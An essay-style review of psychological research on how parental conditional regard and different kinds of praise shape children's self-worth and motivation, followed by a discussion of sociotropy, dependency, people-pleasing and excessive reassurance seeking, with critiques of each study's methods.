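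Comparing the families of adult twins is a more direct way to test whether inherited genes explain the link between parental affection and children's self-worth. A girl whose mother has an identical twin is as closely related genetically to her aunt as to her mother, but only her mother brings her up. If genes alone explained the link, the aunt's affection towards her own child should predict the girl's self-worth just as well as the mother's affection does. If the twins are fraternal, the aunt's affection should predict it half as well.

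In *Associations between the parent–child relationship and adolescent self‐worth*, McAdams, Rijsdijk and colleagues (2016) used data from about 900 pairs of Swedish twins to test whether genes explain the link between parents' affection and adolescents' self-worth. A parent's affection correlated at .20 with the child's self-worth. For an aunt's or uncle's affection, the correlation was .09 in families of identical twins, where genes alone would predict .20, and .08 in families of fraternal twins. Closeness between parent and child gave similar results (.25, compared with .10 and .12). Genes therefore seem to explain little of the link. Parents rated their own affection and adolescents rated their own self-worth, so the link can't come from one person's outlook affecting both ratings.

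McAdams and colleagues measured everything at one point in time, so their results could also arise because cheerful, confident children attract more affection. They cite an earlier study of twins and siblings in which the link between mothers' negativity and children's self-worth was environmental in early adolescence but mostly genetic a few years later. As children get older, their own traits may increasingly influence how their mothers treat them.

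### An experiment with conditional regard

Random assignment can rule out temperament and genes as explanations, because neither affects which group a person joins. Wouters, Thomaes and colleagues (2018), in *How does Conditional Regard Impact Well-being and Eagerness to Learn?*, told 131 psychology students that they would be training their short-term memory, which supposedly predicted success at university and at work. Each student repeated 20 strings of digits. The researchers gave half the students easy strings and a score of 15, and the other half hard strings and a score of 5.

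The experimenter then thanked some students for taking part and said their participation was important, whatever their score. She told other students who had succeeded that she had liked working with them, especially because they had done so well, and told others who had failed that she had honestly expected a lot more.

Conditional regard from the experimenter affected only students' good moods, making them rise more after success and fall more after failure. It did not affect bad moods, willingness to do more training, or how difficult an exercise students chose next. Failure lowered self-esteem and success raised it, but conditional regard changed neither effect.

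The weak results don't count heavily against the theory. Students still rated the experimenter's kindness at 6.15 out of 7 after she told them she expected more, compared with 6.58 among those she thanked after they failed, so the first group can hardly have felt rejected. She was also a stranger, and a parent's disappointment would presumably matter more.

A stronger result wouldn't have shown internalization either. Each student heard a single remark, so none of them experienced the experimenter's warmth rising and falling with their scores. The researchers compared praise or criticism with polite thanks, and they measured the effects while she was still in the room. To show that students had adopted her standard as their own, they would have needed to find the students still judging themselves by it later, in a new task and without her. According to the theory, internalization takes years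 of dependence on someone the child loves, and no researcher could ethically assign children to that.

An experiment that Wouters and colleagues describe comes closer to showing a lasting effect, though it concerns unconditional regard. Secondary-school pupils imagined a time when someone had accepted them unconditionally, a time when acceptance had been conditional, or some other social event. When they received their grades three weeks later, low grades made pupils feel worse about themselves only if they hadn't imagined unconditional acceptance. This suggests that feeling accepted can cause people to take failure less personally. But the pupils already had memories of unconditional acceptance to draw on, so the experiment doesn't show how a child without them would develop.

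### How much the parenting claim can bear

Parents probably affect how highly children think of themselves. The Swedish and German twin studies support this for affection and warmth, but the evidence for psychological control is weaker. These studies, like the one in China, measured how high children's self-esteem was, not how much it depended on approval.

The difference matters most for conditional positive regard, since its harm may stay hidden until a child fails. Studies that measure the level of self-esteem could therefore miss this harm. They could also detect harm from coldness unrelated to conditions, since a parent who is always cold would lower a child's self-esteem too.

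The direct evidence that conditional regard makes self-worth depend on approval or success is still mostly correlations between answers given by the same person. The claim is plausible, and the stronger studies don't contradict it, but they don't establish it. Even if the whole correlation of .29 were causal, conditional regard would account for only about 8% of the variation in contingent self-worth. That average could hide much larger effects on some children. If Ruth was born more easily hurt than her sister, the same cool evenings could have affected Ruth a great deal and her sister very little.

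## What praise experiments show about approval and motivation

Praise that follows success is a mild form of conditional approval. Researchers can randomly assign what an adult praises when a child does well, although they can't do the same with a parent who is warm only after high marks.

| Kind of praise | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | "You're a good girl" |
| Ability | "You must be smart at these problems" |
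| Effort or process | "You must have worked hard at these problems" |
| Outcome | "That's the right way to do it" |

Researchers usually treat ability praise as a kind of person praise. They also distinguish informational praise, which tells a child how well she did, from controlling praise, which reminds her that she did what somebody wanted ("Good, you did as you should").

### Praise for being clever

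*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six experiments with American fifth graders. In the first, 128 children each spent four minutes on ten pattern puzzles. The experimenter told them all that they had done very well, whatever their real scores. She then told 41 that they must be smart and another 41 that they must have worked hard, and said nothing more to the other 46.

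The children next chose what kind of problems they would like to work on if time allowed. Three of the four options were for problems they would do well on or look clever solving, and the fourth was for problems they would learn from "even if I won't look so smart". They then tried a much harder set, solved an average of 1.6 puzzles out of ten, and heard that they had done a lot worse. After rating the puzzles, they worked on a final set as easy as the first.

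| | Ability praise | Outcome praise only | Effort praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose success over learning | 67% | about half | 8% |
| Wanted to take puzzles home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyed the puzzles (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Change in score from first set to last | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

The score changes of the ability and effort groups differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a very large difference for one sentence of praise. When the children divided a 36-part wheel among possible causes of their failure, the effort group gave 12 parts to not having worked hard enough and the ability group gave 5.

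In two other experiments, Mueller and Dweck questioned children after they had succeeded but before they had failed. The groups were equal in how much they enjoyed the puzzles and wanted to continue. The harm from ability praise, like the suspected harm from conditional positive regard, therefore appeared only after something went wrong.

However, all three groups won approval by succeeding. Approval was just as conditional for the children praised for effort as for those praised for ability, yet the effort group coped best with failure. Conditional approval alone therefore can't explain the difference. Mueller and Dweck propose that ability praise teaches children to treat a score as a measure of how clever they are. If they are right, what Ruth's father said about a high mark may have mattered as well as how warmly he said it.

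### Whose opinion the children were protecting

Another of the experiments, with 88 children, bears more directly on approval. After the final puzzles, each child could read either a folder of strategies or a folder of other children's scores. In the ability group, 86% chose the scores, compared with 23% of the effort group. The children also wrote a description of the puzzles for a child in another state, whom they would never meet, and reported their own scores. In the ability group, 11 of 29 gave a false score, compared with 4 of 30 in the effort group, and every false score was too high.

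Mueller and Dweck take both results as evidence that the children praised for ability had begun to judge themselves by their scores. The choice of folder fits this explanation well, but the false scores fit it less well, because a child who lies still knows her real score and can improve only the reader's opinion of her. Some of these children seem to have wanted a stranger to think well of them, even though the stranger could do nothing for them. Both explanations could be true, since a child who thinks a low score means she is stupid has more reason to hide it.

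The children might also have been afraid of disappointing the adult who had called them smart. To test this, Mueller and Dweck had 46 children get the hard puzzles from a second experimenter, who didn't know how they had been praised. The first experimenter stayed out of sight. The ability group was still less keen than the effort group to take the puzzles home (3.44 against 4.62). Fear of losing the first adult's good opinion therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the children may have cared what the second adult thought.

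### Praise and self-worth at age five

In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) tested whether praise can make self-worth contingent in younger children. Sixty-four kindergartners used dolls to act out four stories in which they did a job well for a teacher. The teacher doll gave person praise to 33 of them, outcome praise to 12 and process praise to 19. In later stories the child's doll made mistakes, such as building a Lego house without windows, and the teacher pointed out each mistake without further comment.

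The researchers asked whether the story had made the children feel good, nice, smart and good at the task, with one point for each yes. After the successes, all three groups averaged about 3.9. After the mistakes, the average was 2.19 for person praise, 3.00 for outcome praise and 3.26 for process praise. Self-ratings fell by about 1.7 points after person praise and 0.7 after process praise. Person praise had made the children's self-worth more contingent, at least for a few minutes.

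In a parallel experiment with 67 children, the teacher doll criticised mistakes. Children told "I'm very disappointed in you" later rated themselves lower than children asked to think of another way to do the job (1.36 versus 2.23). Kamins and Dweck consider this weaker evidence than the praise experiment because disappointment is harsher than a suggestion, whereas all the kinds of praise were equally pleasant.

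The use of dolls allows another explanation. If the teacher in a story calls a girl good whenever she succeeds, a five-year-old may expect the girl to be bad when she fails. Some children in the person-praise group supplied endings such as "I'd be punished", but they may have been following the logic of the story more than revealing how they felt about themselves.

### Children who already doubt themselves

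Mueller and Dweck praised every child, so their results can't show whether ability praise is worse than no praise. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise*, included a group that received no praise. They told 313 Dutch children aged 8 to 13 that they were playing an online game against a pupil from another school while the website's manager watched. After a practice round, the manager wrote "Wow, you're great!" to some children, "Wow, you did a great job!" to others, and nothing about their performance to the rest. The computer then decided who won.

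Among the children who lost, average shame on a scale from 0 to 4 rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after person praise. It barely changed after process praise (0.54 to 0.55) and rose slightly, possibly by chance, after no praise (0.35 to 0.43). The increase after person praise was greatest in children with low self-esteem. Average shame remained low even after person praise.

Brummelman and colleagues offer two explanations. Person praise may suggest to children that others value them only when they succeed, or it may draw their attention to themselves, so that they blame themselves when they lose. Only the first explanation involves conditional regard, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The researchers suggest trying praise such as "You're great, no matter what".

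Researchers asked 357 parents what they would say to imaginary children who had done something well. Person praise made up 30% of the responses to children with low self-esteem and 14% of those to children with high self-esteem. In ordinary families, a link between person praise and insecurity could therefore arise partly because parents give more of it to insecure children.

Adults also give more inflated praise to children with lower self-esteem. In *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues filmed 114 parents giving their children maths exercises at home. The parents praised their children about six times in five minutes, and a quarter of the praise was inflated, such as "Fantastic!" The lower a child's self-esteem, the more inflated praise the child tended to receive (*r* = −.23), even after the researchers accounted for how many answers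 the child got right.

In an experiment at a science museum, 240 children copied a Van Gogh painting and received a note from a supposed professional painter. The note called the drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", or gave no opinion. The children then chose between easy pictures to copy and difficult ones that would teach them more. Compared with plain praise, inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer difficult pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The reduction was statistically reliable only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem, which is about one child in ten if scores are normally distributed.

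The children found inflated and ordinary praise equally sincere, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Brummelman and colleagues think inflated praise sets a standard that insecure children fear they can't meet again. If so, approval may make a child more cautious because she has more to lose.

### Why praise can also strengthen interest

Praise does not generally weaken motivation. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies on rewards and intrinsic motivation. Many measured whether people kept doing a task when they were free to stop. Positive feedback increased this free-choice activity by 0.33 standard deviations and reported interest by 0.31, but the effects were smaller for children than for college students. Rewards for doing a task well reduced free-choice activity by 0.28.

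Psychologists have argued fiercely over how much harm tangible rewards such as money do. A 1994 analysis found little harm, but Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called it seriously flawed. The two sides agree about praise, however. A rival analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, also found that praise increased interest in tasks people already enjoyed.

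Praise differs from money partly because it usually comes as a surprise in these experiments, so people can't have done the task to get it. In the 1999 analysis, expected rewards reduced both free-choice activity and interest. A child who has come to expect praise, as Ruth did for high marks, may similarly start working to get it.

The wording of praise matters too. Corpus and Good (2020) point out that praise affects what children believe about why they are doing a task. Informational praise lets a child conclude that she is good at something she likes, while controlling praise suggests that she is doing it to satisfy an adult. Kamins and Dweck cite a 1983 experiment by Ryan, Mims and Koestner as evidence that controlling praise can undermine motivation.

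These results are compatible with Mueller and Dweck's because the meta-analysis mostly compares praise with no praise and doesn't test how people respond to a later failure. Increased interest is also weak evidence about approval itself. A child may start working on puzzles for praise and end up caring about the puzzles, like Allport's student who took up a subject to please his parents.

### How well the findings hold up

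Li and Bates, in *Does mindset affect children’s ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, repeated the comparison of ability and effort praise with 624 pupils in Harbin, China. In their closest copy of the original experiment, with 190 children, the effort group did better on the puzzles after failure, but only by 0.24 standard deviations. The result was borderline, with a *p* value of .064 in an early version of the paper and .049 in the published one, *You can’t change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019). The groups didn't differ in enjoyment or preference for learning, and the ability group was, if anything, keener to take the puzzles home.

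On similarly easy puzzles, the difference was 0.06 in a second experiment and 0.26 in a third. The three differences average a little under 0.2, compared with 1.3 in the original study. On harder puzzles, there was essentially no difference. Li and Bates conclude that the theory failed, but their results are compatible with a small effect on easier puzzles. Culture might explain some of the gap between their results and the original study's, though they doubt it.

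Li and Bates's third experiment also casts doubt on Mueller and Dweck's explanation that ability praise does harm partly by suggesting that intelligence is fixed. Li and Bates told some children that people can't change their basic ability but get hard things done by working at them. On the easier puzzles, these children scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than the ability group.

Other results are mixed. In one of Mueller and Dweck's experiments, the type of praise made no reliable difference to which problems children chose. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) found that college students reported more intrinsic motivation after process praise than after person praise, but were no more likely to take extra puzzles home. This matters because Mueller and Dweck measured persistence by asking children how much they would like to take puzzles home. A more recent experiment, *Effects of praise from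 a social robot on task persistence*, measured persistence more directly by timing how long children aged 18 to 24 months kept trying to put a disk on a stick it couldn't fit, with and without praise from a robot or a person.

For a study published in 2013, Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues observed 53 children at home between the ages of 14 and 38 months. Children whose parents gave a larger share of their praise for effort were more likely at seven or eight to believe that people can improve their abilities. Praise for personal qualities didn't predict the opposite belief. The parents chose how to praise, so inherited traits or the children's own behaviour might explain the link.

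### From one session to a lasting need

Nobody knows how long the effects of a single remark last, partly because researchers try to undo them. Mueller and Dweck ended each session by explaining that the hard puzzles were for seventh graders and that solving even one was quite an achievement. In their sixth experiment, ability praise for one kind of puzzle affected how children coped with failure on another kind, but only within the same session.

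The experiments also rarely measured how much children wanted approval. A child who craved it might have worked harder after failing to win it back, but the children Mueller and Dweck praised for ability wanted to stop. That looks more like discouragement or avoiding disapproval. Apart from misreporting their scores, the children had few chances to show that they would give something up to be well thought of.

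A longer experiment is feasible because teachers already praise both ability and effort. Researchers could randomly assign some teachers to comment mainly on ability and others to comment mainly on methods for a school year. The following year, when the children have a new teacher, a stranger could give them lukewarm ratings and then let them give up a small prize to improve the stranger's opinion. If the children who had heard more ability praise were more upset by the ratings and more likely to give up the prize, the year of praise would have changed how much they needed approval, not just how they felt about a puzzle.

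## Dependency, people-pleasing and reassurance seeking that persist at a cost

A child who gives up a small prize to improve a stranger's opinion loses little, but some adults seek approval in ways that harm them far more. They agree to things they resent, or ask for signs of love so often that their partners tire of them. Allport's businessman worked for security until the work made him ill and sometimes poor. The equivalent for approval would be someone who keeps seeking it after this has begun to drive people away. Clinical psychologists have studied several groups of people who might fit this description.

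### Sociotropy and dependency

In 1983 the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck and two colleagues described sociotropy, a personality disposition to depend heavily on others' acceptance. According to *Sociotropy, Autonomy and Emotional Symptoms in Patients with Major Depression*, sociotropic people overvalue closeness and acceptance because these boost their low self-esteem. Beck contrasted sociotropy with "autonomy", meaning basing self-esteem on achievement, independence and control. Self-determination theorists instead use "autonomy" to mean the feeling that one's actions are freely chosen.

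The psychoanalyst Sidney Blatt described a similar pair of types. His dependent type fears abandonment and turns to other people for help under stress, while his self-critical type sets high standards and feels guilty and inferior. *Anaclitic-sociotropic and introjective-autonomic personality dimensions and depressive symptoms* (Marfoli, Viglia and colleagues, 2021) treats Beck's types and Blatt's as equivalent. The Ruth who wants her tutors and colleagues to think well of her is closer to the sociotropic type, and the Ruth who has kept her father's standard is closer to the self-critical one.

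The 30 sociotropy statements in Beck's Sociotropy–Autonomy Scale cover worry about disapproval, worry about separation, and pleasing others. A later questionnaire, the Personal Style Inventory, includes the statement "I feel I have to be nice to other people". Both questionnaires, like Blatt's 66-statement Depressive Experiences Questionnaire, mix a wish for approval with a wish for company or help, although a person can have one without the other. For example, a man recovering from a stroke may dread losing his carer but not mind what she thinks of him.

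Dependent personality disorder is further still from a simple need for approval. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes it as an excessive need for other people's care that leads to submissive, clinging behaviour and begins by early adulthood. A diagnosis requires at least five of eight signs. The person:

- struggles with everyday decisions without a great deal of advice and reassurance
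- needs others to take responsibility for most major areas of life
- finds it hard to disagree, for fear of losing support or approval
- finds it hard to start things alone, through lack of confidence
- goes to great lengths for care and support, even volunteering for unpleasant tasks
- feels helpless when alone, for fear of being unable to cope
- urgently looks for a new relationship when a close one ends
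- worries unrealistically about having to manage alone

Only one of the eight signs mentions approval, and a person can meet the criteria without it. Ruth, who runs a pharmacy and enrols in courses on her own initiative, probably wouldn't meet them even if she thought about her colleagues' opinions all day.

### What a people-pleasing questionnaire measures

"People-pleaser" is a popular term, not a diagnosis. It usually means someone who puts other people's wishes before her own, often because she finds it hard to refuse. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults, 56% of women and 42% of men applied the term to themselves. This behavior overlaps with the part of sociotropy that concerns pleasing others, but a people-pleaser needn't feel helpless when she is alone or want anyone to run her life.

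The best-known quiz on people-pleasing, 24 true-or-false statements by the psychologist Harriet Braiker, had never been properly tested. In *The Mental Health Implications of People‐Pleasing*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a Chinese translation on a final sample of 2,203 first-year students at one university. They kept 13 statements, which fell into separate groups for thoughts, behaviour and feelings.

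Kuang and colleagues dropped several statements about approval. One was that it was extremely important to the respondent that nearly everyone like her, and another was that people would stop liking her if she no longer put their needs first. Both overlapped with more than one group of statements, which is a good statistical reason to drop them. Kuang and colleagues also argued that seeking approval is too ordinary in a culture that values harmony to be a sign of people-pleasing. The shorter questionnaire is more consistent, but it reveals less about why people comply.

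Students who scored higher on the questionnaire were more neurotic (*r* = .42) and lonelier (*r* = .41), and had somewhat lower well-being (*r* = −.25). They were no more agreeable (*r* = −.08), although earlier research had linked sociotropy to both agreeableness and neuroticism. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure unhappy compliance more than kindness.

A single measurement may pick out some people whose people-pleasing is only temporarily high. Kuang and colleagues classed 74 students, about 3.5% of their sample, as serious people-pleasers. On a six-point scale, this group averaged 4.96 for people-pleasing behaviour at first but 3.97 a month later. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when researchers measure the same people again, so one high score is weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

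### When relationships fail

Beck's main interest was depression. He proposed that sociotropic people are especially likely to become depressed after loss, criticism or abandonment, and autonomous people after failure or loss of control. In his proposal, the risk depends on the combination of personality and events. As a hypothetical example, 5% of people might become depressed in a year when their relationships go well, whether or not they are sociotropic. A break-up might raise the risk to 10% for most people and to 25% for sociotropic people. If sociotropic people were more prone to depression in general, their risk would be higher in the good years too.

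To test this, researchers have to measure personality first, then record what happens to people and who becomes depressed. In 1989 Constance Hammen and colleagues reported some support from a small group of patients with recurrent depression, whose symptoms tended to appear or worsen after events that matched their personality type. Larger studies have mostly tested simpler claims. *Self-perceived level of competitiveness, tension and dependency and depression risk* followed highly educated, middle-aged adults who weren't depressed at the start. Those who rated themselves as more dependent were more likely to develop depression later, but this association doesn't show that a failed relationship came in between.

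Depression can also make people more submissive. *Distant and Distressed* reports that, in a large cohort, people with a current anxiety or depressive disorder were more submissive than both people who had recovered and people who had never had one. If submissiveness were purely a lasting disposition, the recovered patients should have been about as submissive as the current ones. Some of what looks like a dependent personality in a depressed patient may therefore be a symptom of the depression.

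The theory also predicts more crying, anxiety and bodily complaints among dependent people, and more guilt and feelings of failure among self-critical people. Marfoli and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and found clear support only for the second prediction. In one Israeli sample, loneliness correlated more strongly with self-criticism (.67) than with dependency (.34), though it might seem more typical of people who need others. On this evidence, the Ruth who has kept her father's standard may be at greater risk than the Ruth who wants to be popular.

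Even if Beck is right about break-ups, that wouldn't show that sociotropic people want acceptance for its own sake, because people also become depressed after losing a job they wanted only for the salary.

### Eating to keep a stranger comfortable

Exline, Zell and colleagues (2012), in *People-Pleasing Through Eating*, tested whether sociotropic people would eat to make a stranger comfortable. Students at an American university first completed the Personal Style Inventory. The experimenter then offered a bowl of M&M's to another student, who was secretly working for the researchers, and left the room. This student took a handful, about five on average, then passed the bowl to the participant and asked, "Would you like some?"

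Afterwards, 38 students said they thought she had wanted them to eat. The more sociotropic of these students took more sweets (*r* = .47, or 22% shared variance). They were also more likely to say that they had tried to match her (*r* = .35) and that they had eaten partly to make her comfortable (*r* = .40). Among the 63 students who didn't think she wanted them to eat, sociotropy was unrelated to how much they took (*r* = −.12), so sociotropic people don't just like sweets more.

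To create pressure, the woman told some of the students that she would end up eating all the food herself if they didn't have any, but this made no difference to whether they thought she wanted them to eat. This is a central weakness of the experiment because the comparison then depends on what students happened to believe, and they reported that belief only after eating. Some who had taken a lot may have decided afterwards that she must have wanted them to.

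In a second study, 149 students recalled a time when they were trying to eat less and a companion wanted them to eat more. Sociotropic students were more likely to say they had given in to social pressure (.30), and students who had given in were much less satisfied with what they ate (−.61). They had set aside their own goal to please someone, but eating along with others may well win approval rather than destroy it. Exline and colleagues cite an experiment in which female students liked a companion more if she ate more than they did.

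### Dependent people who stand their ground

Dependent people may want approval from some people more than others, which can lead them to hold their ground in an argument. In 1987, Robert Bornstein and two colleagues paired dependent students with less dependent ones and asked each pair to settle a disagreement. The less dependent student gave way in about 70% of the pairs. When the researchers asked the dependent students about this afterwards, many said they had wanted to impress the experimenter.

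Bornstein concluded that dependent people do whatever they think will strengthen their tie to the person best able to help or protect them. That can mean contradicting somebody less important, so he didn't see dependent people as passive by nature. In later experiments he published with colleagues in 1996, dependent students played themselves down when they wanted a fellow student to like them and promoted themselves when they wanted to impress someone in authority.

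This looks like a strategy, and it counts against the idea that dependent people crave approval indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence that they don't want approval for its own sake. Dependent students who simply value a professor's good opinion more than another student's would behave the same way, even if they expected no help from the professor.

### Asking for love again and again

Excessive reassurance seeking is the clearest candidate for self-defeating approval-seeking. It means repeatedly asking others whether they truly care, even after they have said they do. The psychologist James Coyne described the pattern in 1976 as part of a theory of depression, and Thomas Joiner and his collaborators developed the idea from the 1990s.

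Suppose Daniel, who is mildly depressed, begins to doubt that his girlfriend still loves him. He asks her, she says that of course she does, and for an hour or so he feels better. Then he wonders whether she said it out of pity, or because he had left her no choice, so he asks again. By the tenth time she is annoyed, and eventually she starts to avoid him. Now Daniel has a real reason to doubt her, and he becomes more depressed and asks more often.

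Psychologists disagree about why his girlfriend's answer doesn't satisfy Daniel. Coyne thought that people like Daniel are right to sense that the answer doesn't tell them everything. His girlfriend's words stay kind, but her voice and face show that she is losing patience. Joiner and colleagues suggested that a depressed person enjoys praise but can't believe it because it contradicts his low opinion of himself. In both accounts, Daniel's disbelief may help drive his girlfriend away. William Swann and Jennifer Bosson pointed out that someone who has to keep giving the same sincere answer may feel that her word counts for nothing.

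The hour of relief rewards Daniel for asking, much as relief from fear may have rewarded Solomon and Wynne's dogs for jumping. *Excessive reassurance-seeking, interpersonal rejection, rejection sensitivity and depressive symptoms* proposes a similar theory, in which asking briefly reduces a depressed person's anxious expectation of rejection. But some people may get no relief. In a 21-day diary study of couples, *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals*, people with more dependent attitudes felt worse after their partner gave them emotional support.

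### Whether asking drives people away

In *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008), Lisa Starr and Joanne Davila pooled studies of two links in Coyne's theory. Across 38 studies with 6,973 people, reassurance seeking had a correlation of .32 with current depression, or about 10% shared variance. Across 16 studies, its correlation with rejection was only .14, or about 2% shared variance.

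The second figure, .14, is a problem because rejection is supposed to be how asking for reassurance deepens depression. Even if rejection had a strong effect on depression, with a standardised coefficient of .50, the path from asking to depression through rejection would be .14 × .50 = .07, less than a quarter of the .32 that Starr and Davila found. Most of the link would have to come from something else. Depressed people may ask for more reassurance, or a general insecurity may produce both the asking and the depression.

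Even a correlation of .14 may be too high. Two of the four questions in the usual questionnaire concern other people's reactions, such as whether those close to the person "sometimes get fed up" with the requests, so someone who feels rejected will tend to score higher for that reason alone. People who seek reassurance may also see more rejection than there is. The correlation was weaker when researchers asked friends or partners about rejection instead. Anagnostopoulos (2025), who studied 110 people and informants who knew them, likewise found more significant correlations in people's own reports than in the informants'.

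Defenders of the theory can reply that an average across all participants hides the cases that matter. In Joiner's first study, in 1992, college roommates rejected mainly mildly depressed men who had low self-esteem and sought a lot of reassurance. Studies of couples also leave out relationships that have already ended, which may include the worst cases.

A thesis experiment supports the first reply. In *Do you really love me?*, Cannon (2012) put the partners in about 100 student couples in separate rooms and compared three groups. In two of the groups, each partner chose five questions from a list of 15 for the other to answer, and the experimenter then replaced these choices with fixed questions. One of these groups received relationship questions that they believed their partner had chosen, such as "Do you still feel as strongly for me as you did at the beginning". The other received trivial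 questions, such as what they would wish for from a magic lamp. The third group never saw the list and answered the relationship questions at the researchers' request. This allowed Cannon to separate the effect of believing that a partner had asked the questions from the effect of having to answer them.

| Apparent request from a partner who was | Frustration (1 to 7) | Closeness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
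| Higher in depressive symptoms | +0.65 | −0.85 |
| Lower in depressive symptoms | −0.24 (possibly chance) | +0.85 |

The figures compare participants who thought their partner was seeking reassurance with the other two groups combined. A request that seemed to come from a partner with few depressive symptoms made people feel closer, perhaps because it sounded like interest in the relationship. Requests made people feel less close if the partner had many symptoms or low self-esteem.

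Participants received their questions at random, so the experiment shows that an apparent request for reassurance can cause frustration. But Cannon couldn't randomly assign people depressed partners, so some other difference between the couples could explain why the effect varied. A single request also isn't excessive reassurance seeking, and a few of the questions invited criticism, such as one asking what the person disliked about the relationship. People irritated by those questions might not be irritated by "Do you love me?"

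### From one day to the next

Coyne's loop should be visible over days, so researchers can look for it with diary studies. In *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust*, Evraire, Dozois and Wilde (2022) asked 110 Canadian couples to report daily for two weeks how much reassurance they had sought and how much they trusted each other. The partners averaged 32 years old and were mostly happy together.

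Women who were generally anxious about their relationships trusted their partners slightly less on the day after they had sought more reassurance. This fits the part of the loop in which doubt returns. But the partners of anxious people who sought reassurance didn't trust them any less the next day, so there was no sign of the part in which the partner turns away. Evraire and colleagues suggest that it may take more than a day for a partner to lose patience.

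Some of the other results conflict with the theory. When men who usually avoided closeness asked for reassurance, the women they lived with trusted them more the next day, although the men trusted their partners less. Anxious women also trusted their partners more after the men sought reassurance from them. Being asked for reassurance may reassure a woman who doubts that her partner needs her.

Meyer (2020), in *Is Everything Really Okay?*, tracked quarrels and other unpleasant social events among 105 young adults for 14 days. People who often sought reassurance reported more of these events overall. But a person who sought more reassurance than usual one day was no more likely to report such events the next day. Either the damage builds up too slowly for a two-week diary to detect, or people who seek a lot of reassurance have more troubled social lives for other reasons.

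Evraire and colleagues also describe a study in which reassurance seeking by women who feared abandonment predicted lower relationship quality, as reported by their partners. The damage seems to depend more on the insecurity behind the reassurance seeking than on the seeking itself.

### Anxious attachment and unpredictable care

In attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, that insecurity is called attachment *anxiety*. Adults high in attachment anxiety worry that those close to them won't be there when needed. One questionnaire, quoted in *A Dyadic Perspective of Felt Security*, includes the statement "I often worry that my romantic partners don't really love me". Adults high in attachment *avoidance* are uncomfortable with closeness and play down their distress.

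Reassurance seeking correlates more strongly with anxious attachment than with depression (.51 versus .30 in Cannon's sample). When Cannon held attachment anxiety constant, reassurance seeking no longer predicted depression among the men, but it still did among the women. Some researchers therefore regard reassurance seeking as just one of the things anxiously attached people do.

According to attachment theory, anxious attachment begins when a caregiver responds inconsistently. An infant whose mother comes reliably learns to calm himself. If she comes only sometimes, he learns to keep signalling and not to count on her coming the next time. Years later, he may likewise believe a partner's "I love you" when she says it but doubt that it will still be true tomorrow.

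Inconsistent care is easy to confuse with conditional regard because in both cases a child receives warmth only some of the time. Suppose two fathers are each warm on ten of twenty evenings.

| | Warm after a high mark | Warm after a low mark |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional father | 10 of 10 evenings | 0 of 10 evenings |
| Inconsistent father | 5 of 10 evenings | 5 of 10 evenings |

The first father's daughter can win his approval by getting high marks, so she learns to get them, and perhaps to think less of herself when she fails. Studying doesn't help the second father's daughter, so she learns to watch his face and ask whether he is cross. Ruth's extra courses look like the result of the first upbringing, and Daniel's questions like the result of the second. Habits that are rewarded irregularly can also take longer to fade once the rewards stop, which might make the second daughter's habit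 harder to lose.

Conditional and unpredictable affection are hard to separate in real families. A father may be strict about marks one week and forget about them the next. If his daughter hasn't worked out what his warmth depends on, conditional regard will seem unpredictable to her. Studies that measure only how often a parent withdrew affection can't distinguish the two, so some of the harm that researchers attribute to conditions may come from unpredictability.

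The evidence that any of this lasts from infancy is modest. In 2013 Martin Pinquart and colleagues pooled 127 papers that measured attachment security more than once between infancy and early adulthood. The average stability coefficient was .39, but they found no significant stability over intervals longer than 15 years. An anxious adult may have had an unreliable mother, but she may equally have become anxious after her father left or a boyfriend lied to her for two years. Later experience evidently changes people's expectations a good deal, so childhood probably doesn't fix the need for approval permanently.

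### Approval or safety

Most of this evidence fits a search for safety better than a desire for approval itself. Bornstein's dependent students chose whose approval to seek. In Meyer's study, intolerance of uncertainty was the best predictor of reassurance seeking in general, and neither anxiety nor depression predicted it once Meyer accounted for that intolerance. A person who can't tolerate uncertainty about where she stands has a reason to ask again even after a kind answer.

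Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues (2020) combined 102 studies and found that depression was moderately associated with seeking both reassurance and negative feedback. Someone who wanted approval for its own sake would have little reason to invite criticism. They might do so if they mainly wanted to know the truth, or to hear something that matched their view of themselves.

People also seek reassurance when approval isn't at stake. Those with obsessive–compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask a relative whether the door is locked, and those with health anxiety may ask whether a mole looks normal. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* describes a theory that asking reduces a feeling of threat, as going back to check the lock does, and passes some of the responsibility to the person who answers. Daniel's question about love could work the same way, with abandonment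 as the threat.

On the other interpretation, Daniel wants genuine love for its own sake and keeps asking because he never believes he has it. His dissatisfaction with doubtful approval doesn't show that he wants approval only as a means, just as someone who sends back a forged painting may still love art. If he wants safety, he should stop asking and think about other things once he is convinced that she loves him, whereas if he wants approval itself, he should still enjoy hearing it and might keep seeking it. Evraire and colleagues found that people in longer relationships sought slightly less reassurance, which somewhat favors the safety interpretation, but insecure couples may also have been more likely to break up early.

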